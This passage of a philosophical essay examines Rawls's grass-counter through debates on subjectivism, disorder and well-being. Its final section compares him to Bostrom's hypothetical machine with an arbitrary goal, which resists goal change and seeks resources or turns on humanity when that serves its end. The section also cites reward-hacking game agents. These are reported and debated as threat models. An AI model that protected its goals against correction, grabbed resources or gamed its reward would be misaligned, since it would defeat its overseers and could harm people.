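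Parfit reserves "irrational" for extreme cases. He compares it to "wicked", which we don't use for every minor fault. He thinks a desire that is only weakly or less obviously contrary to reason is open to criticism but may not deserve the stronger word. He thinks preferring an hour of agony tomorrow to an hour of mild pain now is irrational, but less so than the preference about Tuesdays, because the delay might at least seem to be a reason to care less about the agony.

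This makes some of the usual objections to the grass-counter look too strong. Griffin called the grass-counter's desire irrational and pointed out that the information is useless and interests nobody. Those facts help show there is little reason to want the information, but they don't give anyone a strong reason *not* to want it, the way agony gives the other man a strong reason not to choose Tuesday.

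But counting takes time, so a lack of reasons to count can become a more serious problem. A man with nothing else to do on a Sunday may want to count a lawn for no reason, and it is difficult to see what he is doing wrong. If he could spend the day on something he had much better reason to do, we could criticise him for *preferring* to count. This criticism applies much more strongly to Parfit's mathematician, who passes up great and useful discoveries, than to Rawls's man, who would get no pleasure from the alternative.

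The grass-counter example resembles the Tuesday example once counting requires enough suffering. If the grass-counter could finish a lawn only by enduring a wasp sting, that would seem reasonable for someone who loves counting. Enduring a week of untreated toothache would seem foolish, and accepting months of agony for one more accurate total would be about as bad as scheduling agony for Tuesday. An objectivist can explain this by comparing the reasons on each side. A desire theorist has to compare the strengths of the man's desires, and so must conclude that the agony is worth it if he wants the total badly enough.

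Chappell argues that, for a subjectivist, a desire to experience agony or to count blades of grass "robotically" would matter just as much as an equally strong desire to avoid agony. Someone who counts robotically lacks the pleasure that gives Rawls's man his reason to count. Even so, there is much more to be said against wanting agony than against wanting to count robotically, which may be pointless at worst.

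### Imagining the eccentrics properly

Sharon Street thinks these examples persuade us only because we don't imagine them in enough detail. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) calls such people "ideally coherent eccentrics", whose bizarre values fit together perfectly and would survive any amount of reflection. Philosophers use them to attack views like Street's, on which a person's reasons depend on his own attitudes. Her general answer is that once we imagine an eccentric in full, it no longer seems incredible that he has the reasons his attitudes give him. If it still does, we may have failed to conceive of him at all, and may only be picturing an ordinary person and calling him eccentric.

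If we picture Rawls's grass-counter as a colleague who has taken to crawling around the park, we will think he is ill. But imagine another intelligent species whose ancestors lived on grass and survived hard winters only if they knew exactly how much was left. Their descendants no longer need to count it, but they love doing so, gather in the evenings to count together, and can't understand our concerts. It would be rather parochial to tell them that they had no reason to count. Rawls's man is alone in his taste, which makes his life lonelier, but it isn't obvious that company would give him a reason he otherwise lacks.

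An objectivist might reply that we have made the creatures' behaviour easier to explain but no more worthwhile. Rawls denied that an evolutionary explanation of our liking for complex activities justifies it. We have also given these creatures pleasure and friendship, which are good reasons on almost any theory. To test Street's view, we would have to take those away, and then it would be less clear that the creatures had any reason to go on.

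Counting grass harms nobody, so it is an easier case for Street than an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to torture people for fun. Most of us don't want to admit that he has a reason to do it. According to a commenter on the philosophy blog exapologist (2013), part of Street's reply is that we should set aside our intuitions about strictly *moral* reasons, which may differ from a person's reasons overall. She can then say that Caligula's torturing is monstrous and that he still has reason to do it. Many people will find that shocking, though less so if "has reason" doesn't imply approval.

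### Two ways to be indifferent, and a third

In his blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Richard Chappell describes Street's treatment of the Tuesday case and objects to it. Street considers two ways to fill in the story.

Perhaps the man's attitude changes at midnight. On Monday he doesn't care about Tuesday's agony, but when Tuesday comes, he cares very much and wishes he had chosen differently. His earlier self arranges suffering that his Tuesday self tries to escape. We may then be reacting to something like cruelty to another person, and mistaking it for irrationality.

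Or perhaps he is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even while he is having it. Street imagines a man called Indy whose peculiar evolutionary history makes him detached from pain every Tuesday, like a Buddhist monk who can walk calmly over hot coals. Since Indy doesn't suffer in the usual way on Tuesdays, it is sensible of him to have his operations then.

Chappell objects that Indy isn't indifferent to Tuesdays as such. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he would notice that he had stopped minding pain and conclude that it was Tuesday. He is responding to a change in how pain feels to him, as anyone would. We need to imagine a man who has the same psychology all week and cares about the date of his pain even when the experience would be exactly the same.

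Chappell tests whether Indy is such a man by offering him a choice. He can have a machine give him the complete experience of intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by making him believe it is Wednesday, so that his detachment can't protect him. Or he can have only moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on a Tuesday, and he never had the strange attitude Street set out to defend. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

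This is a strong objection to using Indy as a defence of Future-Tuesday Indifference. Street made the man look sane by removing the agony, but the preference for agony was what made the case difficult. She could still use the other half of her general answer and say that nobody has succeeded in imagining Chappell's man. We can write that he dreads a dull ache on Wednesday and shrugs at torture on Tuesday, but it is hard to know what he is thinking while he signs the consent form. Still, an attitude can be both baffling and possible, and if he is possible, Street has to say what reasons he has.

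### Can a subjectivist explain the reason to avoid agony?

Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, agrees with Parfit that everyone has a reason to avoid agony, and argues that a subjectivist can explain why.

Sobel starts from a claim Parfit accepts, that a sensation is agony only if the person having it intensely dislikes it. Disliking something looks very much like wanting it to stop. Parfit denies that likings and dislikings are desires, partly because we can like only what we are now experiencing, and partly because a liking, unlike a desire, can't be fulfilled. Sobel replies that a permanent preference for Lagavulin over Talisker isn't fulfilled once and for all by drinking a glass of Lagavulin, but it is still a preference. He also doesn't see why any differences between likings and most desires should stop a subjectivist from saying that likings provide reasons.

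He also thinks a subjectivist should give authority to attitudes that are accurately informed about their objects. Nobody is better informed about what a sensation is like than the person having it. So the dislike of present agony, which was raised as a problem for subjectivism, is the kind of attitude subjectivists should trust most.

Sobel's reasoning strongly supports the grass-counter, who has spent thousands of hours on lawns and knows exactly what counting is like. If he loves it, his attitude is about as well informed as anyone's taste in whisky, and people don't usually ask for further justification of such a taste.

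But the man who is indifferent to Tuesdays makes his choice on Monday, before he dislikes anything. As Chappell reports, Sobel suggests that subjectivists might accept a Reasons Transfer Principle, which holds that if a person will later have a reason to get something, he has a reason now to help bring it about. By this principle, the man already has a reason on Monday to choose the other appointment, because on Tuesday he will have a reason to escape his agony. The principle is attractive in ordinary cases. If a student knew that she would love counting grass at forty, it would make sense for her to start saving for a house with a lawn.

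Parfit would say that anyone who accepts this is no longer a subjectivist. He holds that on a desire-based theory only a person's present desires count, including those he would now have if he deliberated, and that appealing to future desires the person doesn't care about means appealing to a value-based theory. Sobel finds this account of subjectivism surprisingly narrow, and thinks Parfit's argument would refute fewer theories than he supposed even if it worked. To that extent they are arguing about a label, but Chappell raises a problem that remains whatever we call the theory. The principle gives the man a reason to *avoid* the agony, but the original claim was that he has a reason to *want* to avoid it. Subjectivists can find reasons for action in desires much more easily than they can find reasons for having those desires.

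### What each side has to accept

A subjectivist who doesn't adopt Sobel's principle has to accept that someone could know everything about his future agony and have no reason to prevent it. Adopting the principle avoids that conclusion, but it makes a person's reasons depend on more than what matters to him when he chooses. On either view, a desire to count grass gives a person as good a reason as a desire for friendship, if he wants both equally and both desires survive the right procedure.

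Those who side with Parfit have to accept that some things are worth wanting whether or not anyone wants them. Parfit believed that such truths about reasons are irreducibly normative, meaning that we can't restate them as facts about psychology or any other part of the natural world. Many philosophers find it hard to see what could make them true or how we could discover them. Parfit's defenders also need to say which things are worth wanting, and it is much easier to agree that we have reason to avoid agony than to agree on whether counting blades of grass is worthwhile.

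Some of the disagreement is about the word "irrational". T. M. Scanlon proposes using it only for people who fail to follow their own judgments about their reasons. Suppose you learn that your operation has moved from this afternoon to next year, and you feel mildly relieved, although you think that mere delay is no reason for relief. On Scanlon's usage you are being irrational, while the man who gladly schedules his agony for a Tuesday may not be. Parfit finds this misleading, because it applies the harsher word to the lesser fault. He would use "irrational" for whatever deserves the strongest rational criticism. But he says their views don't really differ, since they agree that the preference about Tuesdays is much worse than the relief.

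Neither usage gives good grounds for calling Rawls's man irrational. He does not believe that he ought to be doing mathematics instead of counting grass, so Scanlon could not call him irrational for acting against his own judgment. Parfit reserves the word for what deserves the strongest criticism, and a harmless activity that the man enjoys hardly deserves that.

Parfit and Street would disagree even if no one used the word "irrational". Suppose a man doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and on Monday a friend tells him that Tuesday's operation will be agonising. Parfit thinks she has given him a good reason to change the appointment, whether or not he cares. Street thinks it is a reason for him only if it connects with something he values. It is much harder to think of anything comparable to tell the grass-counter. His friend could say there are better things to do than count grass,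 but he has tried mathematics and knows he will never enjoy it.

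## Whether something is wrong with the man himself

Most people who met the grass-counter would wonder what had happened to him before they wondered about his reasons. Rawls expected this, so he suggested that the man might be neurotic and count grass to avoid people.

Rawls concedes that the man may count grass to avoid people. If so, counting is only a means, and he might do better to stay in a locked room than to count in a public park. Treatment might also let him seriously consider plans that he can't now. We could test this explanation by sending everyone else in town away for a month. If he stopped counting, he was probably doing it to avoid them, but if he continued as usual, he probably likes counting.

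For Rawls, a neurotic man's plan can still be good for him. If the neurosis were incurable, counting could be the best plan open to him, however he came to need it. A diagnosis matters to Rawls because it affects our view of the man's alternatives.

People who say that something is wrong with the man may have different faults in mind. A psychiatrist would look for a *clinical* defect, something in him that isn't working properly and is harming him. A follower of Aristotle would look for a *natural* defect, a way in which he falls short as a human being. A friend might suspect only a *comparative* defect, the lack of an ability that would make his life better. Someone with no ear for music may have a comparative defect and still be healthy.

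### When counting is a symptom

Compulsive counting is a common symptom of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), according to *Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health. People with OCD generally can't control their obsessions or compulsions, spend more than an hour a day on them and have significant problems in daily life as a result. They get no pleasure from the compulsions, though they may briefly feel less anxious. The grass-counter spends more than eleven hours a day counting, but he enjoys it, organises the rest of his week sensibly and pays his rent. The man who can't walk past a lawn until he has counted it fits the description of OCD much better.

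Someone watching the two men might not be able to tell them apart. In *‘Autism is the Arena and OCD is the Lion’*, Long, Cooper and Russell (2024) interviewed 15 autistic adults with symptoms of OCD about how such behaviour feels from the inside. Autism's features include intense interests and repetitive behaviour, so the participants could compare these with OCD. They described their autistic routines and interests as part of who they were, and OCD as an intruder. None of them mentioned a positive emotion in connection with OCD.

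Participants generally found disruptions to an ordinary routine a bother, but disrupting a routine that OCD had taken over could cause a meltdown. We could therefore learn a lot about the grass-counter from how he reacts when a groundsman asks him to move. His reaction might change over the years, though. One participant said that special interests could turn obsessive and disruptive, and a man who took up counting for pleasure might eventually become afraid to stop.

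### Does a disorder have to do harm?

Ruling out OCD doesn't rule out every disorder. On Jerome Wakefield's influential "harmful dysfunction" analysis, a person has a disorder only if some mechanism in his body or mind is failing to do what it evolved to do and the resulting condition harms him, or deprives him of a benefit, by the standards of his culture.

The grass-counter may well meet both conditions. Human beings presumably evolved to enjoy food, company and sex, so something probably isn't working in a man who enjoys none of these. Most people in his culture would also say that he is missing out. The disorder would be his lack of other enjoyments, not his love of counting.

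Bošnjak (2023), in *Is Autism a Mental Disorder According to the Harmful Dysfunction View?*, describes problems with both the dysfunction and harm conditions. We have little evidence about what most mental mechanisms evolved to do, and may never get it. On harm, Bošnjak cites Rachel Cooper's objection that whole societies can be wrong about whether a condition is bad. If everyone in the grass-counter's town loved counting and found friendship tiresome, he would be considered healthy there but ill in a town with different values, even though his brain was the same.

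Judging harm by local standards also hides a dispute. Rival theories of well-being disagree about whether a man who doesn't want friends is worse off without them, so a psychiatrist who diagnoses the grass-counter because he has no friends has already taken a side in that dispute.

Harm can also come from outside the person. Bošnjak gives the example of homosexuality, which isn't a disorder because any harm associated with it is most likely caused by other people's hostility. Similarly, if the grass-counter's only trouble were that children laughed at him in the park, it would be the children's behavior that needed correcting.

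Christopher Boorse thinks that a disorder needn't do any harm. According to Wakefield (2014), he and Boorse both require a dysfunction in some part of the person, but for Boorse that is enough. In reply to Wakefield, Boorse (2024) gives five examples of harmless skin disorders. On this view, the grass-counter could have a disorder of enjoyment much as someone can have a harmless patch of discoloured skin. A doctor could diagnose it without implying that the man's life was going badly, and Rawls could accept the diagnosis without revising his account.

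### Do absorbing interests harm people?

Nobody has found a real grass-counter to study. The closest research concerns the "special interests" of autistic adults, but they don't match Rawls's example. Many have several interests and enjoy other things, and their interests are often far from trivial. Caldwell-Harris (2026), in *Autistic interests*, analysed 260 posts from online forums and found academic subjects in 56 per cent of them. A fifth of the posts described intellectual curiosity about very different fields. These people are moving up the chains of increasingly complex activities that the grass-counter ignores.

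Many autistic people also value company. In *I have to charge my social battery*, Øverland, Hauge and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 autistic people in their twenties, who said that relationships with family, friends and pets mattered to their quality of life, and that immersing themselves in their interests did too.

The research can still show whether people who spend a great deal of time on one thing tend to have worse lives. Grove, Hoekstra and colleagues (2018), in *Special Interests and Subjective Wellbeing in Autistic Adults*, drew on a Dutch register of 687 autistic adults. Participants reported how many days a week and hours a day they spent on their interests, and rated their overall well-being and their satisfaction with areas such as health, work, leisure and social contact. About two thirds had a special interest, and the journal version of the study reports no difference in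 well-being between them and the rest.

Among people who had an interest, those who pursued it for its own sake tended to report higher well-being, while those who spent more time on it tended to report lower well-being. The grass-counter does both, so the findings don't clearly predict his well-being. The study also can't show that long hours make people unhappy, since unhappy people may retreat into their interests.

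*Special Interests in Autism* (Bayer and Dziobek, 2026) compared 60 autistic adults with 122 non-autistic adults, using a 43-item questionnaire. The autistic participants spent an average of 28.6 hours a week on their interests, about twice as long as the non-autistic participants. The group differences below are in standard deviations.

| What the questionnaire measured | Autistic participants compared with the others |
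|---|---|
| Using the interest to cope with difficult feelings | Higher by 0.64 |
| Learning and knowledge | Higher by 0.61 |
| Joy and other positive emotions | No significant difference |
| Self-worth | No significant difference |
| Negative consequences and stigma | Higher by 1.39 |

The last row is the worrying one. Across both groups, people who spent more time on their interests also reported more negative consequences, even after Bayer and Dziobek controlled for autistic traits and social anxiety. But the scale combined other people's disapproval with burdens that came from the interest itself, so it can't separate the kind of harm Wakefield has in mind from harm that would end if other people stopped disapproving.

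The same study bears on the neurosis hypothesis. Autistic participants were much less likely than the others to seek out a familiar person when they felt anxious, sad or lonely, and more likely to turn to their interest. They said that their interests helped them to cope, and Bayer and Dziobek recommend that therapists encourage this, though from outside it might look like hiding from people. So a grass-counter may be looking after himself rather well even if he is avoiding company.

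Psychologists who study passion in the general population ask how a person engages with an activity. *Passion, Trait Self-Control, and Wellbeing* describes a model with two kinds of passion. Someone with a *harmonious* passion takes part willingly, feels in control and fits the activity in with the rest of life. Someone with an *obsessive* passion feels an uncontrollable urge to take part, and the activity fits badly with the rest of life. *Passion for Violently Themed Music and Psychological Well-Being* found that harmonious passion for such music predicted well-being and obsessive passion predicted ill-being. An earlier study had found much the same for fans of other music, so the way people engaged with the music seemed to matter more than the type of music.

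If that holds for lawns, the triviality of grass may not harm the man psychologically. He counts willingly and could stop for a fire alarm, so his passion looks harmonious. But a harmonious passion has to fit in with the rest of a person's life, and he has very little else in his. For a real person, eighty hours a week would usually mean neglecting friends, sleep or work that he cared about, whereas Rawls stipulates that the man has no such pleasures to neglect.

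### The bee that doesn't dance

A happy, healthy man could still fall short as a human being. The British philosopher Philippa Foot developed this idea in *Natural Goodness* (2001), starting from the way we judge plants and animals. As Levy (2009) explains, a slow deer is defective because deer need speed to escape, and it remains defective even if a swift deer runs into a trap and the slow one doesn't. Honeybees dance to tell one another where to find food. A bee that doesn't dance is defective too, although it may not suffer itself.

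Foot thought a trait could be judged good or defective only if it plays a part in the life of the species, so an unusual marking on a deer's flank is not a defect. A fondness for counting grass is probably like that marking. The man's inability to enjoy company is more serious, because people depend on one another to bring up children, look after the sick and get the harvest in. Like the bee, he might be comfortable himself but contribute little to the group.

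This would be a judgment about what sort of human being he is, and it would leave open whether counting is good for him, which Foot also addresses. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Philippa Foot*, she denied that satisfying a desire or giving pleasure is enough to make a thing good. She also held that a person with practical wisdom must recognise that protecting and sustaining human life matters more than mere pleasure. Rawls's man may pass this test, since he stops counting to eat and earn his rent, but the man who goes on counting while his daughter needs medical care plainly fails it.

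Scott Woodcock has raised a dilemma for Foot, which Jessy Jordan tries to answer. If we infer human defects from facts about our species, we may get morally objectionable results, such as calling people defective because they can't have children. If we reject those results, we must be relying on a standard that didn't come from those facts. Jordan accepts that Foot relies on such a standard but thinks this does no damage, because Foot wasn't trying to *prove* a particular conception of human goodness. That may save Foot's theory, but it makes the theory less useful against the grass-counter, because anyone who doubts that he is defective will also doubt the conception of human life that implies he is.

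Rawls's own account of a good person is less demanding. A good person has, to a higher degree than average, the moral qualities that it is rational for citizens to want in one another, such as a firm sense of justice. The grass-counter's neighbours want him to keep his promises and respect their property, but they have no particular reason to want him to enjoy chess.

The neurosis hypothesis ought to worry Rawls more than he lets on. He thinks that people acquire a sense of justice gradually, through love for parents who have loved them and then through friendship and trust with others who do their part. A boy with an early aversion to human company might miss these stages, and Rawls says that a person without such ties lacks the guilt people normally feel when they let others down. But the man may still have formed the ties, since Rawls stipulates only that counting is his one *pleasure*,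 and someone can love his mother without enjoying her company.

### Pleasures he can't have

The mildest criticism is that the grass-counter would be better off if he could enjoy more things. Having only one pleasure is risky, because if snow covers the park for five weeks or he hurts his knees, he has nothing else to enjoy. A man who also liked cards could play those instead. This is a reason to think the grass-counter unlucky even if every hour on the lawn is as good for him as he believes.

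If the grass-counter's inability to enjoy friendship is a comparative defect, it depends on what we compare him with. Dogs enjoy smells that people barely notice, and we don't usually feel sorry for ourselves about it. If lacking an ability one could enjoy were always a defect, everyone would have thousands of defects. We notice the grass-counter's because nearly everyone else can enjoy friendship, which makes his case sadder to look at but may not make it any worse for him.

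### A pill for the grass-counter

Suppose a doctor offers him a safe pill that would let him enjoy friendship and mathematics while still loving grass as much as before. This case removes Rawls's stipulation that nobody can change him.

| View | Would the pill make him better off? |
|---|---|
| Hedonism | Yes, unless it brought more loneliness and grief than new pleasure |
| Desire theory | Only if he could satisfy the new desires without frustrating the old one too much |
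| Bruckner's view | Much as for the desire theory, and he could easily explain the new desires |
| Fletcher's list | Yes, because he could have friends and more pleasure |
| Perfectionism | Yes, because he could form close relationships |
| Combined view | Yes, because he would enjoy things that are worth enjoying |

The hedonist can argue that the pill would give him more pleasure. He already does ten hours of mathematics a week and gets no pleasure from it. If an hour of counting gives him 9 units of pleasure, his 80 hours of counting give him 80 × 9 = 720 a week. If he took the pill, kept the same timetable and came to enjoy mathematics as much as counting, he would get 90 × 9 = 810, not including any pleasure from new friendships.

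The desire theory implies, surprisingly, that gaining a second love can make Lukas much worse off, because he can't do both things at once. On the invented figures used earlier for his version, he scores 10 for an hour on the lawn and −4 for an hour at his desk, so his usual week of 80 hours on the lawn and 10 at his desk scores 760. Now add a constant desire to be doing mathematics, with a strength of 9. Each hour on the lawn frustrates this desire and each hour at his desk satisfies it, so an hour on the lawn now scores 1 and an hour at his desk scores 5. His usual week then scores only 80 × 1 + 10 × 5 = 130. Even if he spent all 90 hours at his desk, he would score 450.

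A desire theorist can reply that people who love two things seldom want to do both every minute. Someone who wants to play tennis on Saturday and garden on Sunday can do both. If the pill gave the man desires like that, it would probably do him good. Still, the result shows why a desire theorist can't assume that more interests make a life better.

Rawls should probably advise him to take it, by the principle of inclusiveness. But the man would have to give up some counting to see his friends, so the principle doesn't settle the matter by itself.

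He might refuse the pill. If he counts because he enjoys it, he has little to lose, since the pill would not affect that pleasure. But if he cares about getting lawns counted, he may fear that the pill will make him leave the park early to meet people. On a desire-based view of reasons, he might then have no reason to take it, even if he would later be glad he had. Parfit would say that the pleasures he stood to gain gave him a reason, whether or not he cared about them yet.

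Parents who learned that their baby would grow up to enjoy nothing but counting grass would have an easier decision about whether to change this. The baby has no projects to give up yet, and on almost any view of well-being, she would be better off with more ways to enjoy her life. The parents would need to be sure that they were acting for her sake and not to spare themselves embarrassment.

A pill that *removed* the love of counting would be much harder to justify. Long and colleagues warn that treatment for OCD can mistakenly target repetitive behaviours that help autistic people, and taking away a child's one reliable pleasure could harm her more than leaving her alone. Parents could choose the pill that adds pleasures without thinking that counting grass is worthless, since they would have nearly as good a reason to give it to a child who would otherwise enjoy only the cello.

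## The grass-counter and a machine with an arbitrary final goal

People who build an artificial intelligence have some influence over what it pursues, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned them not to rely on its intelligence to give it sensible goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends what he called the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from a graph with intelligence and final goals on perpendicular axes, where nearly every point represents a possible mind if the thesis is true.

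Bostrom's examples of machines with arbitrary final goals resemble Rawls's grass-counter. One machine's only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Others would calculate the decimals of pi forever or make as many paperclips as possible.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions to the thesis. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. He takes no stand on whether odd goals are irrational, because he only needs them to be compatible with great skill. Griffin could therefore call counting grass a crazy aim and still accept the thesis.

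Bostrom's paper doesn't mention Rawls's man, so the comparison rests on the structure of the two cases. Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* has a closer parallel to the grass-counter, in a passage quoted in the essay *Complex Novelty*. Peer, who lives as software, has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. He proved several important results in group theory just before he took up woodwork. Unlike Rawls's man, he will soon move on, because a program he calls his exoself gives him a new passion at random intervals.

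Bostrom has also written about trivial pursuits in human lives. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* is about how people could find purpose if machines did everything better. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* quotes a passage from the book suggesting that a person's 162,330th cup of tea may be worth no less than one drunk a century earlier. The number is one more than Peer's total, presumably as a reference to Egan. So Bostrom has nothing against small, repeated pleasures, and his worry in 2012 was about what a powerful machine might do to achieve a trivial goal.

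### Two grass-counters

Suppose a company builds a machine whose only final goal is to get as many blades of grass counted as possible.

| | Rawls's man | The machine |
|---|---|---|
| Final end | Counting grass | Getting grass counted |
| Can it change? | No, by stipulation | It has a reason to prevent this |
| General ability | Gifted at mathematics | As great as we like |
| Useful work | Mathematics, to pay the rent | Anything that pays for more counting |
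| Enjoyment | Plenty | Perhaps none |
| Harm to others | None | Possibly a great deal |

Rawls stipulates that nobody can change the man. Bostrom gives a reason to expect that a machine would protect its goal. If a grass-counting machine came to prefer chess, it would count less grass, which is a bad result by its present goal. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as a machine that adopts a new goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it.

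The grass-counter and the machine both do useful work only as a means to their final goals. The man does excellent mathematics for his clients while he needs money for rent, but if he inherited a fortune, he would drop them at once. Bostrom fears a much worse case. A machine might help people for years because that was the best way to calculate more decimals of pi. If it then expected to calculate more by destroying humanity, its behaviour would change immediately.

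The man is safer than the machine partly because he enjoys counting. He wants to do the counting himself, so a thousand assistants would leave him with less to do. He could count for no more than his 112 waking hours a week, however many lawns he owned. The machine's goal is a result, which assistants, factories and extra lawns would all help produce.

A modest goal might not make the machine much safer. Suppose it has to count just one lawn, and its first total has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. If each recount cuts that chance to a tenth, it falls to 0.1 per cent, then 0.01 per cent, but never reaches zero. Bostrom uses the same reasoning about a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. If checking doesn't interfere with any other goal, the machine will keep checking and acquiring resources for more checks. The grass-counting machine would also have a reason to stop the groundsman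 from mowing the lawn, whereas the human grass-counter would merely lose his total.

In Rawls's full theory of the good, a rational plan must also respect other people's just claims. If the man could count grass only by trespassing in his neighbours' gardens, his enjoyment wouldn't make the plan acceptable. A machine's goal might not include such a limit, although Bostrom thinks people could deliberately build a superintelligence that valued human welfare.

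### Goods that serve almost any end

Income and liberty are on Rawls's list of primary goods, which people generally need whatever else they want. Bostrom has a similar list for machines. He argues that almost any final goal would give an intelligent agent reason to stay in existence, keep its goal, improve its reasoning and technology, and acquire resources. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis.

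Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* treats the two lists as uses of the same idea, that we can work out what agents have reason to do without knowing much about their goals. Rawls drew the optimistic conclusion that people who wanted primary goods would agree on fair principles for sharing them, while Bostrom concludes that a machine might take everything.

Their circumstances differ as much as their goals do. Rawls also assumes that people prefer more primary goods to less, but his people have to live together, and none can simply impose terms on the rest. Bostrom is most worried about a machine with no serious rivals, which wouldn't need anyone's agreement.

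Sharadin doubts the pessimistic conclusion. As he reconstructs the argument, agents have an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes their goals, and acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Almost any superintelligent agent therefore has a reason to acquire them. Sharadin accepts the first premise but argues that the second depends on what "promotes" means. He considers accounts of promotion based on probability and on fit, and concludes that neither supports the second premise.

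The meaning of "promote" matters for the grass-counting machine. Suppose that promoting a goal means making success more likely. A machine with all summer to count one lawn will almost certainly succeed already, so owning the asteroid belt would barely improve its chances. As the recounting example suggests, that tiny gain could still be a reason to acquire the asteroids if doing so had no drawbacks, but it would be a very weak reason that any real drawback could outweigh. A machine that had to count as much grass as possible would have a much stronger reason to acquire more land.

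*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the orthogonality thesis a more modest role. Training a system to be very capable doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or dislike power. So if agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, nobody should be *extremely* confident, before releasing a new system, that it won't seek power. The argument doesn't depend on predicting that the system will have a goal like counting grass.

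Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that a machine could in principle have a fair claim to primary goods, even if it felt nothing. They give the example of a system devoted to scientific inquiry, which could use income to buy computing power. They rely on Rawls's later work, in which being a person requires a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. They don't think current AI systems have these capacities.

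Rawls's man can meet that standard, even if he decides to keep counting grass every time he reconsiders his plan. Bostrom's machine may have no sense of justice, and it has a reason to prevent any revision of its goal. Even if it could make good use of an income, it might not be entitled to one.

### What an imaginary man can show

Rawls describes a man with great ability and a trivial end, and the description doesn't seem contradictory, which gives the orthogonality thesis some support. *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the thesis for philosophers, argues against the instinct that a sufficiently smart AI would work out the right morality by itself. Its stated aim is to get people who hold this view to argue for it instead of assuming it. The grass-counter can help with that, because his intelligence hasn't led him to give up a trivial end.

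The grass-counter is paid to solve hard problems, and he solves them well without caring about them. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, imagines aliens who offer people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips, but they would want the money for other things, just as the grass-counter wants his fee so that he can count grass. Both cases show that someone can pursue a goal skilfully without valuing it for itself. They leave open whether a mind's only final goal could be a worthless one.

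The Aristotelian principle gives little reason to expect that a machine would get bored with counting grass. Rawls offers the principle as a fact about human beings and suggests that natural selection explains it, so a machine with a different history might not prefer complex activities. A world of grass-counting machines would be much like the case Rawls allowed for, in which the principle doesn't hold for anyone.

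In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) also traces values to evolution, but concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn from text that people wrote, and he argues that they absorb human values from it along with human knowledge. He adds that an intelligence without such values would face the *frame problem*. Any action has so many possible consequences that no computer could evaluate them all, and the machine would have no way to tell which ones mattered.

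This is a good reason not to picture a language model as a blank mind with a goal attached. The model may well have picked up something like our preference for chess over checkers. But a system can represent what people value without being motivated by it, much as the grass-counter may know why people admire mathematics. Heylighen also holds that these models get their goals from users' prompts and have no drives of their own. But a prompt can contain a silly goal, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe agents built on language models that already pursue complex tasks over long periods with some self-direction.

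Rawls's example can't show that anyone could build a grass-counting superintelligence, or that anyone is likely to. Bostrom notes that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible without being easy to produce. He does think simple goals would be easier to build into a machine than human values.

But counting grass is harder to specify than it sounds. Petersen (2016) points out in *Superintelligence as superethical* that even the goal of making paperclips leaves open whether staples count, and whether a paperclip too small to hold paper is still a paperclip. The goal of counting grass leaves open whether a blade split by the mower is one blade or two, and whether seedlings and plastic turf count. Rawls's man can settle such questions by doing whatever he enjoys. The designers of a grass-counting machine would have to answer them in advance or let it learn the answers.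 Calculating pi raises far fewer such questions, so it is a better example of an easily specified goal.

Some real systems pursue pointless ends competently. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung discusses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its designers specify. Programs trained this way to play video games sometimes find a trick for collecting points, such as going round in circles, and stop playing the game as intended. These programs are better evidence about machines than Rawls's imaginary grass-counter, but their tasks are narrow. Dung leaves open whether designers could train a system to handle a wide range of real problems with just any reward.

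### Would a cleverer machine stop counting?

A 2023 forum essay, *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, argues that great intelligence might lead a machine to drop a worthless goal. The argument assumes that some things are worth pursuing whatever anybody thinks. A machine clever enough to take over the world would have to know calculus, and it would be strange if it could discover abstract truths about mathematics but none about value. If it were fully rational, it would act on what it had learned. The essay gives the orthogonality thesis roughly even odds of being true. It also warns against relying on imagination, since we can just as easily imagine a genius who reasons perfectly about everything except evolution.

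Even if this argument works, it may not give Rawls's grass-counter a reason to stop. The essay's main example of something worth pursuing is pleasure, and he gets 80 hours of it a week by counting. This defence would not apply to a machine that felt nothing while it counted.

Richard Chappell replied in the comments that a thinker can be procedurally rational without being substantively rational. He believes in truths about value but doubts that intelligence alone leads to them. He compares possible beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each a fully coherent set of views. Reasoning takes a thinker towards one of these centres, but nothing marks out the true one. A machine that started with grass might therefore end up with a coherent philosophy of grass. The essay's author answered that reasoning also lets us grasp new truths, as it does when we learn what is possible and impossible.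 Chappell suggested that mistakes about possibility may turn out to be incoherent, whereas false moral views don't seem to be. If so, a machine's learning calculus is poor evidence that it would also learn what is worth doing.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. These people assume general intelligence like ours, but more of it, when they argue that a machine would escape human control, and only skill at reaching a given goal when they argue that it could have any goal. Müller and Cannon point out that a human being brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this goal and revise it, and they see no reason why a machine with greater general intelligence couldn't do the same. A superhuman Go program never evaluates its goal, but it also processes nothing beyond the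 board, so it is hard to see how it could threaten anyone.

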